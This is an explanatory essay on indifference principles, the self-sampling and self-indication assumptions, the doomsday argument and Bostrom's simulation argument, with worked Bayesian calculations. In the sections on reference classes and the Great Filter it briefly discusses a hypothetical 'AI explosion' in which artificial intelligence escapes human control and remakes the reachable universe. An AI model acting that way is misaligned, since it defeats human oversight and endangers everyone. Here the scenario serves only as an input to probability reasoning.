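# Indifference principles in the doomsday argument and Bostrom's simulation argument

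## What it means to be indifferent about which observer you are

The doomsday argument and the simulation argument, both from the philosophy of probability, draw large conclusions about humanity's future from very little evidence. The doomsday argument starts from your place in the order of all human births and concludes that humanity will probably die out sooner than other evidence suggests. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, from *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations like ours die out before they acquire vast computing power, almost none of those that acquire it want to simulate their ancestors, or we are almost certainly living in such a simulation.

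Both arguments need a rule for dividing your confidence among the observers you might be, where an observer is, roughly, any being that has experiences and can reason about them. Several such rules exist that differ a good deal in strength, and someone can accept one and reject another.

### Credence and Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes two norms for credences. First, your credences in a set of possibilities, exactly one of which must be true, should be non-negative and sum to 1. Second, when evidence rules out a possibility, its credence should drop to 0, and the others should all be multiplied by the same factor so that they sum to 1 again.

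Your conditional credence in A given B is your credence in A on the supposition that B is true. It equals your credence that A and B are both true, divided by your credence in B. For example, your credence that a fair die landed on 1, given that it landed on an odd number, is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3.

Suppose now that somebody tosses a fair coin out of your sight and fills an urn with ten balls. After heads the urn gets nine red balls and one blue; after tails it gets three red and seven blue. You reach in and draw a red ball. How confident should you be that the coin landed heads? Before the draw, your credence in "heads and a red ball" was 1/2 × 9/10 = 0.45, and your credence in "tails and a red ball" was 1/2 × 3/10 = 0.15. Those are the only ways to draw red, so red had a total credence of 0.60, and heads accounts for 0.45 of it. Your new credence in heads is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. This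 is Bayes' rule, which in general form reads:

P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

In the urn case, the first term on the right is easy to calculate because you drew blind from a known stock of balls. Nobody drew you from a stock of observers, so using a fact about who you are as evidence, in place of the red ball, requires a further rule that gives the probability of that fact under each hypothesis.

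### The principle of indifference and its trouble with cubes

The oldest candidate is the principle of indifference, under which you give several alternatives equal credence if you know of no reason to favour one over another. John Maynard Keynes named it in 1921, though he was critical of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002). A century earlier, Laplace had built a theory of probability on the idea, defining the probability of an event as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones. The obvious objection is that this definition is circular, since it is hard to say what "equally possible" means if not "equally probable". The circularity does little harm for dice and cards, because everyone agrees, for example, that a die has six faces and that the faces are alike.

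Without such an agreement, the principle contradicts itself. Joseph Bertrand showed this in the nineteenth century with chords of a circle, but a cube is a simpler example. Suppose you know only that a cube's side is between 0 and 1 metre long. If you are indifferent over lengths, the probability that the side is under half a metre is 1/2. But you also know only that the cube's volume is between 0 and 1 cubic metre, and a side under half a metre means a volume under 1/8 of a cubic metre. If you are indifferent over volumes, the probability is therefore 1/8, and if you are indifferent over the area of a face, it is 1/4. The same event gets three different probabilities, although your ignorance is the same in each case.

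Under the indifference principle, you divide your credence evenly among possibilities, but the principle doesn't specify which ones. *The Principles of Probability* (Swanson 2024) describes it as a heuristic with no rigorous formulation in ordinary probability theory, and builds a richer formal logic to give it one. Philosophers who argue about observers have mostly restricted indifference to a narrow class of questions instead. Observers come in whole numbers, so if you might be any of five people, there is a natural way to divide your credence, as there is with the faces of a die but not with the cube example.

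### Beliefs about where you are in the world

Questions about which observer you are concern self-locating belief, which is belief about who, where or when you are in the world, as opposed to what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) gives the standard examples. In one, the philosopher John Perry followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged his cart only when he came to believe that *he* was making one.

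David Lewis described an extreme case of this idea, in which two gods know every fact about their world but neither knows which of the two he is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. No further fact about the world would help them, because they already know them all.

Lewis's remedy was to assign credence to centered worlds. A centered world is a possible world with a marked individual and a marked time, like a map with a "you are here" arrow. The two gods know which possible world they are in, but each divides its credence between the two individuals it could be. The rules that follow all concern how to assign credence to who and when you are, and they are ordered from weakest to strongest.

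### Exact duplicates

In his 2004 paper *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, the philosopher Adam Elga imagines that Dr Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false or misleading messages, writes to tell him that it has created an exact duplicate of him in a replica of his base. The duplicate is having the same experiences as Dr Evil, including reading this message. The Force will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders within ten minutes.

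Elga concludes that Dr Evil should have the same credence that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr Evil, and that he ought to surrender. On this view, Dr Evil cannot dismiss the threat to the duplicate by appealing to his memories of being Dr Evil, safe in his base, because the duplicate has the same apparent memories and could reason in the same way.

The rule behind this verdict is Elga's "Similar centered worlds deserve equal credence". Two positions are similar only if they feel exactly alike from the inside *and* belong to the same possible world. Without the second condition, the rule would absurdly require you to give equal credence to your ordinary life and to a different world in which you are a brain in a vat with the same experiences. With it, the rule applies only when you think your own world contains copies of your present state of mind. Elga borrows an example from Hartry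 Field, in which a maintenance man is dusting brains in vats and notices that all of them are receiving a program called "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If he is confident that many of them are in exactly his state of mind, he should be confident that he is one of them.

Elga uses a thought experiment about a coin toss to argue for an even split of credence, rather than merely some doubt. While a man called Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, then duplicate him however it lands. When Al wakes, he could be the original or the duplicate, and the coin could have landed heads or tails, so there are four positions he might be in. Elga makes three claims about Al's credences in them.

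- His credence in heads should be 10%, since he has learned nothing about the toss.
- It should also be 10% on the supposition that he is Al, since the duplication happens either way.
- It should again be 10% on the supposition that he is *either* Al after heads *or* the duplicate after tails.

By the last two claims, "Al after heads" gets 10% of the credence it shares with "Al after tails", and also 10% of the credence it shares with "the duplicate after tails". The two tails positions must therefore have equal credence. Tails has a total credence of 0.9, so each tails position gets 0.45. Each heads position then gets 0.05, and Al's credence that he is Al is one half.

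Only the third claim is controversial. Elga defends it with a variant in which the researchers wake only one of the pair, Al after heads or the duplicate after tails, and put the other into a coma. Elga reasons that someone would wake in this same state whichever way the coin landed, so waking is no evidence about the coin. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022) reply that this is circular, because the step is justified only if one already assumes indifference.

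Arithmetic supports them. Suppose Al trusts his memories enough to have credence 0.9 that he is the original, however the coin landed. His credence that he is Al after heads is then 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and his credence that he is the duplicate after tails is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Given that he is one or the other, his credence in heads is one half, not 10%. These credences are coherent. Al thinks that waking is evidence about the coin, and merely insisting that it isn't does not refute him.

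So the coin argument does not prove the rule. But any reason Al has for leaning towards being the original is one the duplicate has too, and it misleads the duplicate. That seems a good reason for Al to split his credence evenly, although Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, rejects the rule even for duplicates. Elga has a different worry, that Dr Evil could protect himself in advance by filling his base with hundreds of brains in his own state of mind, each facing torture if it *does* surrender. The Force could answer with thousands of its own, Dr Evil with millions, and the fate of the Earth would depend on what Elga calls a "brain race".

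### Different minds, when you do not know which group is yours

Elga's rule does not cover real people, because they are not duplicates of one another. A stronger rule covers observers with different memories and experiences. If you have no information about which group of these observers you belong to, your credence that you are in a particular group should equal the fraction of observers who are in it. Bostrom calls his version the bland principle of indifference.

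In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom (2002) imagines a world that consists of a dungeon with a hundred cells and one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red, and every prisoner knows this but cannot see the colour of his own. If you are one of the prisoners, your credence that you are in a blue cell should be 90%. This holds even if the prisoners are all different people, so long as their differences have no known connection with the colour of their cells. The cells also need not have been assigned at random, and the prisoners could have been in them since the beginning of the universe.

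If all hundred prisoners bet on blue, ninety win. Bostrom admits that this is not yet an argument for a credence of 90%, because ninety would also win if they were all certain of blue. But people who are certain will accept any odds, and ten of them would lose their stakes. If all the prisoners share one credence, as their equal evidence suggests they should, 90% is the only credence at which a bookmaker cannot guarantee himself a profit from the group as a whole.

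The observers need not live at the same time. In an example Bostrom takes from the philosopher John Leslie, three people receive an emerald in one century and five thousand people receive one in a later century. If you have an emerald and don't know which century you are in, the indifference principle implies that you should bet on the later one, at odds of five thousand to three. The principle no longer applies if someone shows you a calendar, because you then know which century it is.

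### Observers you know you are not

The strongest rule, the self-sampling assumption (SSA), still applies after you learn the date. Under SSA, you should reason as if you were randomly drawn from all the observers in a set called your reference class. SSA uses "as if" because nobody supposes that observers were actually assigned to bodies at random.

Bostrom imagines a machine that tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. After tails it makes one room, with a black-bearded man inside. After heads it makes that room and a second one, whose occupant has a white beard. You know all this and find yourself in a dark room, then the lights come on and you see that your beard is black. Under SSA, the probability of a black beard is 1 given tails, since the only observer has one, and 1/2 given heads. If you gave heads and tails equal credence in the dark (a rival rule gives different credences),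 Bayes' rule now gives tails a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or 2/3.

This is easy to accept when you are in the dark and don't know the colour of your beard. A white beard would have proved heads, so a black one must be some evidence for tails. But SSA gives the same answer to a man who has always known the colour of his beard. He never doubted which observer he was, yet for the calculation he must still count the white-bearded man as someone he might have been. For this reason, Bostrom denies that SSA is straightforwardly a restricted version of the principle of indifference, which concerns what to believe when you are ignorant of something.

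Bostrom's main reason for accepting so strong a rule comes from cosmology. Astronomers measure the background radiation of the universe at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and they reject a theory on which it is 3.1. In a large enough universe, however, someone will get a reading of 2.7 on either theory, if only by hallucinating it. The bare fact that someone observed 2.7 is therefore no evidence for one theory over the other. The evidence against the second theory is that *we* observed 2.7, since only a tiny fraction of observers would do so if that theory were true. Bostrom argues that scientists need SSA, or something much like it, to get from that fraction to a probability. This is a serious argument for some sampling rule, but it doesn't settle who belongs in the sample.

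Whether something counts as an observer sometimes makes no difference to your credence. If polar bears occupy ten of the blue cells in the dungeon, your credence in blue becomes 80/90 whether or not bears count, because you know that you are not a bear. The classification matters when the rival hypotheses imply different numbers of observers. With the white-bearded man in the second room, your credence in tails is 2/3. If a rock replaces him, it returns to 1/2, because a rock is not an observer and you could not have been a rock. Bostrom's unsettled borders of the reference class include cases like a chimpanzee, a Neanderthal, a superintelligent computer, and a person who could not follow the reasoning. Your credence about a coin thus depends on how you classify the occupant of a room that you know you are not in. Choosing whom to count raises the same problem as choosing between length and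 volume, which counting observers had seemed to avoid.

The simulation argument uses a rule of indifference among different minds for cases where you do not know which group is yours. The doomsday argument uses the self-sampling assumption, with all humans past, present and future as the reference class, and applies it to people who already know they live in the early twenty-first century.

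## The doomsday argument: from birth rank to a forecast of extinction

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived the doomsday argument in the early 1980s but did not publish it. Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, credits the philosopher John Leslie with the first account in print, in 1989. In 1993 the astrophysicist Richard Gott published a separate version in *Nature*, based mainly on time rather than numbers of people. Gott assumed that we observe humanity at a random moment in its existence, so there is a 95% chance that we are in the middle 95% of it. If so, humanity's future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. For a species 200,000 years old, that means between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

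Olum (2000) objects in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* that Gott's rule ignores what we know about how long things of a given kind last. For a Broadway show that has just opened, the rule gives a 97.5% chance of closing within 156 days, but the figure for shows that opened between 1970 and 1990 was 78%. Carter and Leslie's version can include such knowledge, and most of the later debate is about their version.

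### The calculation

Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, introduces the argument with two urns. One holds ten numbered balls and the other holds a million, and you don't know which is which. You draw ball number 7 from one of them. That urn almost certainly holds ten balls, because the chance of drawing a 7 is one in ten if it does and one in a million if it doesn't. The urns represent possible human histories, and the balls represent people, numbered in order of birth.

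About 100 billion people have been born so far, though some estimates are nearer 50 billion. Suppose that only two totals are possible: 200 billion people, if humanity dies out fairly soon, and 200 trillion, if it lasts and spreads. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with all humans as your reference class, you are equally likely to hold any of the N places in a history of N people. So the probability of your birth rank is

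P(your rank | 200 billion people) = 1/200 billion

P(your rank | 200 trillion people) = 1/200 trillion

Your rank is 1,000 times as probable if the smaller total is correct, so by Bayes' rule you multiply your odds on that total by 1,000. Even odds become 1,000:1, a credence of 99.9%. If you began with a credence of 1%, your odds rise from 1:99 to 1,000:99, a credence of about 91%.

Your birth rank is evidence about the total number of people who will ever live, even though any particular rank is improbable in a large population. A rank above 200 billion would have proved the larger total, so a lower one must count against it, just as the black beard counted against heads. Every rank up to 200 billion counts against the larger total by the same factor, so uncertainty about how many people have lived so far hardly matters.

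The conclusion is about the total number of births and doesn't give a date for extinction. If the smaller total is correct, 100 billion people are still to be born. That would take about 700 years at the current rate of about 140 million births a year, or about 7,000 years at a tenth of that rate.

The forecast also depends heavily on the prior, meaning your starting credences. Schwarz's *Reasoning about doom* drops the assumption that there are only two possible totals and begins with equal credence in every total from 1 to 10<sup>100</sup>. After the SSA update, a total of exactly 100 billion is still 1,000 times as probable as one of exactly 100 trillion. But there are so many more large totals than small ones that the chance that most humans are yet to be born is above 99%. This prior is hardly sensible, since it puts 90% of your credence on totals above 10<sup>99</sup>, which is more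 people than there are atoms in the observable universe. If you instead start with equal credence in each tenfold range of totals, the update gives an even chance that the total is below 200 billion, or twice your rank. Depending on the prior, the same birth rank can therefore lead to confidence in a long future, confidence in a short one, or neither.

### Adam, Eve and the deer

Schwarz suggests a case in which the prior is not in dispute. In it, we have built a device that will destroy humanity if an unmeasured digit of a physical constant is even, and will guarantee us millions of years if it is odd. Before considering your birth rank, you should give each possibility a credence of one half. Under SSA, learning your early rank should then make you almost certain that the digit is even.

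Bostrom devised stranger cases, which Adelstein (2024) quotes at length in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*. In one, Adam and Eve are the only people so far, and they know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. Adam wants to eat without hunting, so the couple firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Suppose that the chance of such a deer is 1 in 10,000, and that a child would bring the eventual number of humans to 10 billion. If the deer comes and they stay childless, Adam's probability of being one of the first two humans was 1; otherwise it was 2 in 10 billion. SSA therefore multiplies the odds on the deer by 5 billion, so Adam should put them at about 500,000 to 1 in favour.

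Bostrom accepts that Adam's expectation is rational, but denies that Adam has any power over deer. He argues that Adam is in a very unusual position, and that sound probabilistic reasoning misleads some people in such positions. Adelstein replies that this misses the complaint, because everyone agrees that a reasonable person can be wrong. He finds it hard to believe that Adam's expectation is reasonable in the first place, when all Adam knows about the deer is that its chance of appearing is 1 in 10,000.

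Another response, suggested by Ćirković, is that Adam should doubt the set-up and expect something else to keep his descendants few. Adelstein answers with a case that leaves little room for such doubt. A random number generator picks a number from 1 to 50, a bomb will destroy the world if the number is 47, and humanity faces few other threats. With the two totals used above, SSA would raise your credence in 47 from 2% to about 95%. The real doomsday argument has the same structure, except that nobody knows what would cause the extinction. This ignorance makes the conclusion easier to accept, but it gives no reason to think the inference is any better.

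### Who belongs in the reference class

In his notes for the Anthropic Preprint Archive's *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom writes that he thinks the doomsday argument is not valid. His main objection is that it works only with particular choices of reference class, and that nothing compels you to make them.

The choice of reference class matters a great deal when the future may include posthumans or machine minds. Suppose that there will be 200 billion humans whether or not 199.8 trillion machine minds come after them. If machine minds are in your reference class, your rank is 1,000 times as probable if they never exist, and you should bet heavily against their existence. If they are not in your class, it has 200 billion members either way, and your rank is no evidence about whether they will exist.

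If the reference class excludes machines, the doomsday argument still counts against a future with trillions of humans, but humans might die out because machines replaced them. In *SIA says AI is no big threat*, Grace (2010) considers an "AI explosion", in which artificial intelligence escapes human control and reshapes the reachable universe. Grace argues that under SSA, you should strongly doubt that this will happen if AIs are in your reference class, and strongly expect it if they are not. The forecast is therefore of little use until someone settles whether AIs belong in the reference class.

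Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, explains why a supporter of SSA cannot avoid the problem by choosing the narrowest possible reference class, the people who have exactly your evidence. Everyone in that class has your evidence, so the evidence has probability 1 on any hypothesis under which at least one such person exists, and it cannot favour one of these hypotheses over another. Bostrom's cosmological case for SSA, which needs our temperature readings to count against some theories of a large universe, would then fail.

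Bostrom showed in 1996 that the argument weakens if extraterrestrials exist and the reference class includes them. Suppose there are 200 trillion of them, whatever happens to humanity. The class then has about 200 trillion members if humanity ends early and 400 trillion if it doesn't, so the factor of 1,000 shrinks to 2. Olum finds it very strange that our prospects should depend on beings we may never be able to contact.

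Mogensen, in *Doomsday rings twice*, thinks that critics overstate the problem of choosing a reference class, because anyone who reasons from frequencies has to choose one. An insurer, for example, must decide whether to treat a driver as typical of all drivers or of drivers the same age. But an insurer can check which classes have predicted accidents well. Nobody can test the doomsday argument's reference classes this way, because there is no record of other humanities that went extinct.

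### The self-indication reply

The most common reply to the doomsday argument accepts the SSA update but changes the credences that go into it. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they contain. Bostrom's archive credits Dennis Dieks with the idea, though Dieks's first paper did not show that it exactly cancels the doomsday shift. Others later showed this, and Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock defended a version in 1999, shortly before Olum did.

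Suppose the two totals again start at even odds. A history of 200 trillion people contains 1,000 times as many observers as the smaller one, so your existence moves the odds to 1,000 to 1 in favour of the larger total. Your birth rank then favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1, which makes the odds even again. For every total N large enough to include you, the weight N multiplied by the likelihood 1/N is 1, so your credences end up where they began.

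| Initial credence in 200 billion | After SSA alone | After SIA, before birth rank | After SIA and birth rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10% | 99.1% | 0.01% | 10% |
| 1% | 91% | 0.001% | 1% |

The same cancellation applies to Adam, so his credence that a deer will appear stays at 1 in 10,000. Adelstein argues that only SIA gives this result. If a larger population does not make your existence more probable, then learning that you came early must make a smaller population more probable.

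Olum argues for the weighting with a case in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people after heads or a thousand after tails, in numbered rooms. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. SSA alone makes you 99% confident of heads, and adding SIA returns you to one half. Olum compares this with an experimenter who fills the rooms from a large pool of volunteers. If she chooses at random, being chosen favours tails by 100 to 1, and your low room number cancels that. If she had guaranteed you a place however the coin landed, being chosen would not be evidence about the coin, and your low room number should make you 99% confident of heads. But she could not have guaranteed places to all thousand people in the tails experiment, because only ten of them would have had a room after heads. God's people all have the same information, so Olum concludes that random choice is the better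 model.

Leslie replies that there is no pool of possible people from which actual people are drawn, and that you could not have observed your own nonexistence. The two camps disagree mainly about this, and calculation cannot settle it.

### The presumptuous philosopher

SIA has a drawback, which Bostrom illustrated with a story about cosmologists. They have narrowed the options to two equally well-supported theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely to be true. In Carlsmith's version, which is worse for her, the physical evidence comes to favour the smaller universe by a thousand to one, and she still bets heavily on the larger one. After she loses and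 the evidence rises to a million to one, she mortgages her house to bet again.

Carlsmith calls this a very bad result but thinks SSA is no better. Suppose the Earth is at the centre of a finite universe, two theories disagree only about how far it extends, and everyone can tell whether they are at the centre. Under SIA, the number of distant observers is then irrelevant, because you know you are not one of them. But a supporter of SSA would announce before the experiment that the universe is the smaller one, since we would be a smaller fraction of all observers in the larger one. Adelstein has a similar case, in which archaeologists find good evidence of quadrillions of prehistoric humans and a philosopher rejects it because it would mean we were born surprisingly late.

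Adelstein also argues that presumption about the past is easier to accept than presumption about the future. We often infer that something improbable happened because it would explain what we see now, and supporters of SIA treat their own existence as another thing to explain. SIA never makes you confident that a fair coin will land heads merely because heads would lead to a larger population later.

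These replies show that SSA has presumptuous implications too, but they do not show that the philosopher's bet is reasonable. Adelstein even accepts that SIA favours theories on which every possible person exists, which is a very strong conclusion to draw from one's own existence. Olum more mildly suggests that a theory might deserve less initial credence the larger the universe it posits. That could cancel the factor of a trillion by which the philosopher favours the larger universe. But applying the same discount to the number of future humans would bring back the doomsday shift.

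### Full indexical conditioning

In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) defend the 1/N factor without starting from SSA. They imagine a reasoner called Alice, defined by everything she knows about herself, including her birth rank. Her evidence is that Alice exists and that she is the one "selected" from all the observers whose evidence someone might have been analysing. They call their method full indexical conditioning, where "indexical" means self-locating.

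Let ε be the tiny probability that the person with Alice's birth rank has all of her other characteristics. If at least that many people are ever born, the probability that Alice exists is ε. The probability that she is selected, given that she exists, is 1/N. The product is ε/N, which again favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1. The 1/N does not cancel, because only one person can have Alice's birth rank, so the people born after her do not make her more likely to exist.

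Radford Neal's full non-indexical conditioning, from 2006, uses only the first part, that someone with exactly these memories exists. The probability of this is ε on both totals, so the doomsday shift disappears. Brewer and colleagues object that Neal's method brings back the presumptuous philosopher problem. Suppose Alice begins with no idea, even to within many powers of ten, how likely life is to arise on a suitable planet. By Neal's method, her existence alone makes her 99.9% sure that the chance is above one in a thousand. If she includes the selection step, she learns little more than that observers had a reasonable chance of arising somewhere.

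The selection step needs a reference class, and Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice is harmless if the class is large enough for the question. Suppose Alice considers herself a random member of the genus *Homo* instead of the species *Homo sapiens*. Her share of the genus equals her share of the species multiplied by the species' share of the genus:

1/N<sub>genus</sub> = (1/N<sub>species</sub>) × (N<sub>species</sub>/N<sub>genus</sub>)

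The factor of 1/N<sub>species</sub> is still there, and the wider class has merely added a second unknown, about which she also learns something.

This works if her credences about the two unknowns are independent, but it fails if she already knows roughly how many other members the class has. If the class also includes 200 trillion known outsiders, as with the extraterrestrials above, the evidence against a large human future falls from 1,000:1 to 2:1, even though the class is larger. So the method explains where the 1/N comes from, but the choice of class can still affect the result. The method also leaves Adam confident that his deer will appear. Brewer and colleagues answer such cases much as Bostrom does, saying that any statistical method misleads people whose data are unusual enough.

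### Forecasts

Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, turns the argument into a risk of extinction of 0.2% a year, with a 13% chance that humanity will not survive the twenty-first century. If r people have been born so far, his formula for the chance that humanity ends within the next B births is

P(extinction within B births) = B/(B + r)

With r at 100 billion and 140 million births a year, this gives about a 10% chance of extinction by 2100 and a 50% chance after some 700 years. Simpson also allows r to be up to three times larger or smaller, which raises the near-term risk slightly. The calculation uses no information about nuclear weapons, pandemics or AI. If people lived much longer and had fewer children, the same number of births could be spread over a far longer period.

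Simpson maintains that the forecast holds under SIA as well as SSA, because a universe can contain many observers either in a few large civilisations or in many small ones. A single civilisation of 200 trillion people has as many observers as a thousand civilisations of 200 billion each, but the small civilisations together contain a thousand people with your birth rank and the large one contains only one. SIA therefore favours the small civilisations by 1,000 to 1.

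But the comparison holds the total number of observers fixed, so shorter-lived civilisations have to be more numerous. If you hold the number of civilisations fixed, each hypothesis gives the same number of people with your rank, and the shift disappears. The second assumption seems more natural, because the number of planets that produce intelligent life has no obvious connection with how long that life survives. Simpson's 0.2% therefore depends on his prior as much as on our birth rank.

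Mogensen replaces birth rank with importance, measured by how much a person's best available action could be expected to change the value of history. Many writers think we live in a "time of perils", when humanity could destroy itself, and that anyone who comes after it will be much safer. If so, we are among the most important people who will ever live. Mogensen supposes that 10 billion people live through this period. Those people are 10% of all humans if the total is 100 billion, but 0.01% if it is 100 trillion. Under SSA, learning that you are one of them raises a 5% credence in the smaller total to 98%.

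Mogensen claims that SIA cannot cancel this shift. You already know that you are *here, now*, at a place and time that someone occupies on either hypothesis. In his view, that knowledge offsets the SIA weighting. It also implies that your birth rank is early, so learning your rank adds no evidence, but it does not imply that you are important, so learning that you are does add evidence.

This last step seems to fail on Mogensen's own figures. Once you know that you are among the first 100 billion people, the chance that you are one of the 10 billion important ones is 10% whichever total is correct, so your importance is not evidence for either total. Mogensen himself leans towards a different response, that we have much less influence over the long-run future than we suppose.

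SIA can also produce gloomy forecasts. Grace starts from the lack of any sign that anyone has colonised or rebuilt the stars around us. Something must therefore stop nearly all matter from giving rise to a lasting, expanding civilisation. Robin Hanson calls this obstacle the Great Filter. It may lie behind us, if life or intelligence rarely arises, or ahead of us, if civilisations like ours rarely get much further.

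An AI explosion would count as passing the filter, because an AI that rebuilt the reachable universe would be visible whether or not it was friendly to its makers. If we are about to cause one, and civilisations at our stage usually do, there can have been very few others at our stage nearby, or we would see the results. If such civilisations usually stall, there could have been many. Suppose one hypothesis has a single civilisation that reaches our stage and goes on to expand, and another has a million that all stall. SIA favours the second by a million to one, because it has a million times as many people in our position. Grace concludes that an AI explosion and peaceful expansion into space are both much less likely than they otherwise appear. A companion post, *SIA doomsday* (Grace, 2010), argues more generally that the filter is probably ahead of us.

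Adelstein replies that SIA also favours a universe with infinitely many people, where an early filter would leave as many observers like us as a late one. A commenter raises a different objection to *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI is unfriendly AI), a later post that makes a similar case without SIA. An AI that spread at almost the speed of light would arrive soon after the first light from its expansion, so nearly everyone it had not yet reached would see an empty sky. Another commenter answers that such expansion would leave few untouched planets late in the history of the universe, and we would then have to explain why we evolved on one of them.

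## The simulation argument: from a fraction of observers to a credence

The simulation argument starts from an estimate of what future computers could do. Bostrom supposes that a civilisation might reach a "posthuman stage", at which it has most of the technology that physical law allows, including vast computing power. It could then run ancestor-simulations, which are computer simulations of its past detailed enough that the simulated people are conscious. If civilisations ran enough of these, most people with experiences like ours would be simulated, and you would have to consider whether you are one of them.

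### Minds and computers

Bostrom assumes that a computer would be conscious if it replicated the computational processes of a human brain in enough detail, for example down to individual synapses. He does not need the stronger assumption that any machine that behaves like a person is conscious.

A common objection is that a simulated brain is not a brain, just as simulated water is not wet. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) replies that this conflates two questions, whether the simulation is made of the same material as a brain and whether it has the causal organisation that consciousness depends on. The objection succeeds if consciousness depends on biological chemistry as such, but if it depends on organisation, the difference in material is irrelevant.

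Nobody has settled whether computer systems can be conscious. In the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), 66 participants gave a median probability of 90% that conscious computer systems are possible in principle. Anyone who shares that estimate should keep a credence of at least 10% that nobody is simulated because computer systems cannot be conscious.

The computing estimates are rough. Matching one human brain might take between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. Bostrom multiplies this by 100 billion people, 50 years each and 30 million seconds a year to get 10<sup>33</sup> to 10<sup>36</sup> operations for all human mental history. (The product is actually about ten times larger.) A computer with the mass of a large planet, built on known engineering principles, could perform about 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second. By Bostrom's figures, it could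 run at least a million ancestor-simulations every second, so the tenfold error hardly matters.

Bostrom thinks simulating people's surroundings would take little extra computation, because the simulators need only prevent people from noticing anything wrong. They could leave out most of the Earth's interior, represent distant stars crudely, and fill in microscopic detail when somebody looks through a microscope. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) argues that no algorithm could reproduce the whole of physics, and concludes that we cannot be in a simulation. Even if the premise is correct, the conclusion doesn't follow, since an ancestor-simulation would not have to reproduce the whole of physics.

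### Counting simulated people

Bostrom's formula for the fraction of people who are simulated uses four quantities:

- f<sub>P</sub> is the fraction of civilisations at our level of technology that survive to reach a posthuman stage.
- f<sub>I</sub> is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, or that have members with the interest and the means.
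- N<sub>I</sub> is the average number of ancestor-simulations that each interested civilisation runs.
- H is the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman.

Suppose there are C civilisations in all. Then C × H people live unsimulated lives before any posthuman stage. The number of civilisations that run simulations is C × f<sub>P</sub> × f<sub>I</sub>, and each of them runs N<sub>I</sub> simulations with H people in each. The number of simulated people is therefore C × f<sub>P</sub> × f<sub>I</sub> × N<sub>I</sub> × H. Dividing this by the total number of people, simulated and unsimulated, cancels C and H:

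f<sub>sim</sub> = f<sub>P</sub> f<sub>I</sub> N<sub>I</sub> / (f<sub>P</sub> f<sub>I</sub> N<sub>I</sub> + 1)

If 1% of civilisations become posthuman, 1% of those are interested in running ancestor simulations, and each interested civilisation runs a million, there are 100 simulated histories for every real one. The simulated fraction is then 100/101, or about 99%.

For the fraction to be as low as one half, f<sub>P</sub> × f<sub>I</sub> would have to be one in a million, which requires at least one of them to be one in a thousand or less. If each interested civilisation ran a trillion simulations, at least one of the two would have to be one in a million or less. Since N<sub>I</sub> could be enormous, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true:

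1. Almost no civilisations at our level reach a posthuman stage (f<sub>P</sub> ≈ 0).
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running ancestor-simulations (f<sub>I</sub> ≈ 0).
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours are simulated (f<sub>sim</sub> ≈ 1).

The argument so far uses no rule of indifference, so someone could accept all of it and still deny that f<sub>sim</sub> bears on whether *they* are simulated.

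### From the fraction to a credence

The bland principle of indifference supplies the missing step. In Bostrom's notation, where SIM is the hypothesis that you are in a simulation and Cr is your credence,

Cr(SIM | f<sub>sim</sub> = x) = x

If you knew that 99% of people with human-type experiences were simulated, your credence that you are simulated should be 99%. This indifference principle applies only if you have no information that makes your experiences more likely, or less likely, to be simulated than other people's.

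Bostrom's main support for it is an analogy with DNA. Suppose a certain sequence occurs in the "junk DNA" of x% of the population, has no noticeable effects, and is not correlated with anything people can observe about themselves. Unless you have had your DNA sequenced, your credence that you carry it should be x%. As in the dungeon, it doesn't matter that the people have different minds. Bostrom thinks that, for all we know, being simulated is just as hidden.

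Bostrom also points out that if almost everyone is simulated and everyone bets that they are, almost everyone wins. As with the prisoners' bets, this supports betting on simulation more than it supports holding a credence of exactly x.

Another argument uses a series of worlds in which 98% of people are simulated, then 99%, then 99.9%, and so on. In a world where everyone is simulated, you can deduce that you are too. It seems plausible that your credence that you are simulated should approach certainty as the fraction approaches 100%, though *Against Self-Location* (2024) denies that it has to approach the certainty you would have if everyone were simulated.

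Finally, Bostrom claims that the principle is immune to Bertrand's paradox, the problem with the cube, because it divides credence only among observers you might be. It does not determine how to divide your credence among theories of what the world is like, so it does not give the three alternatives a third each.

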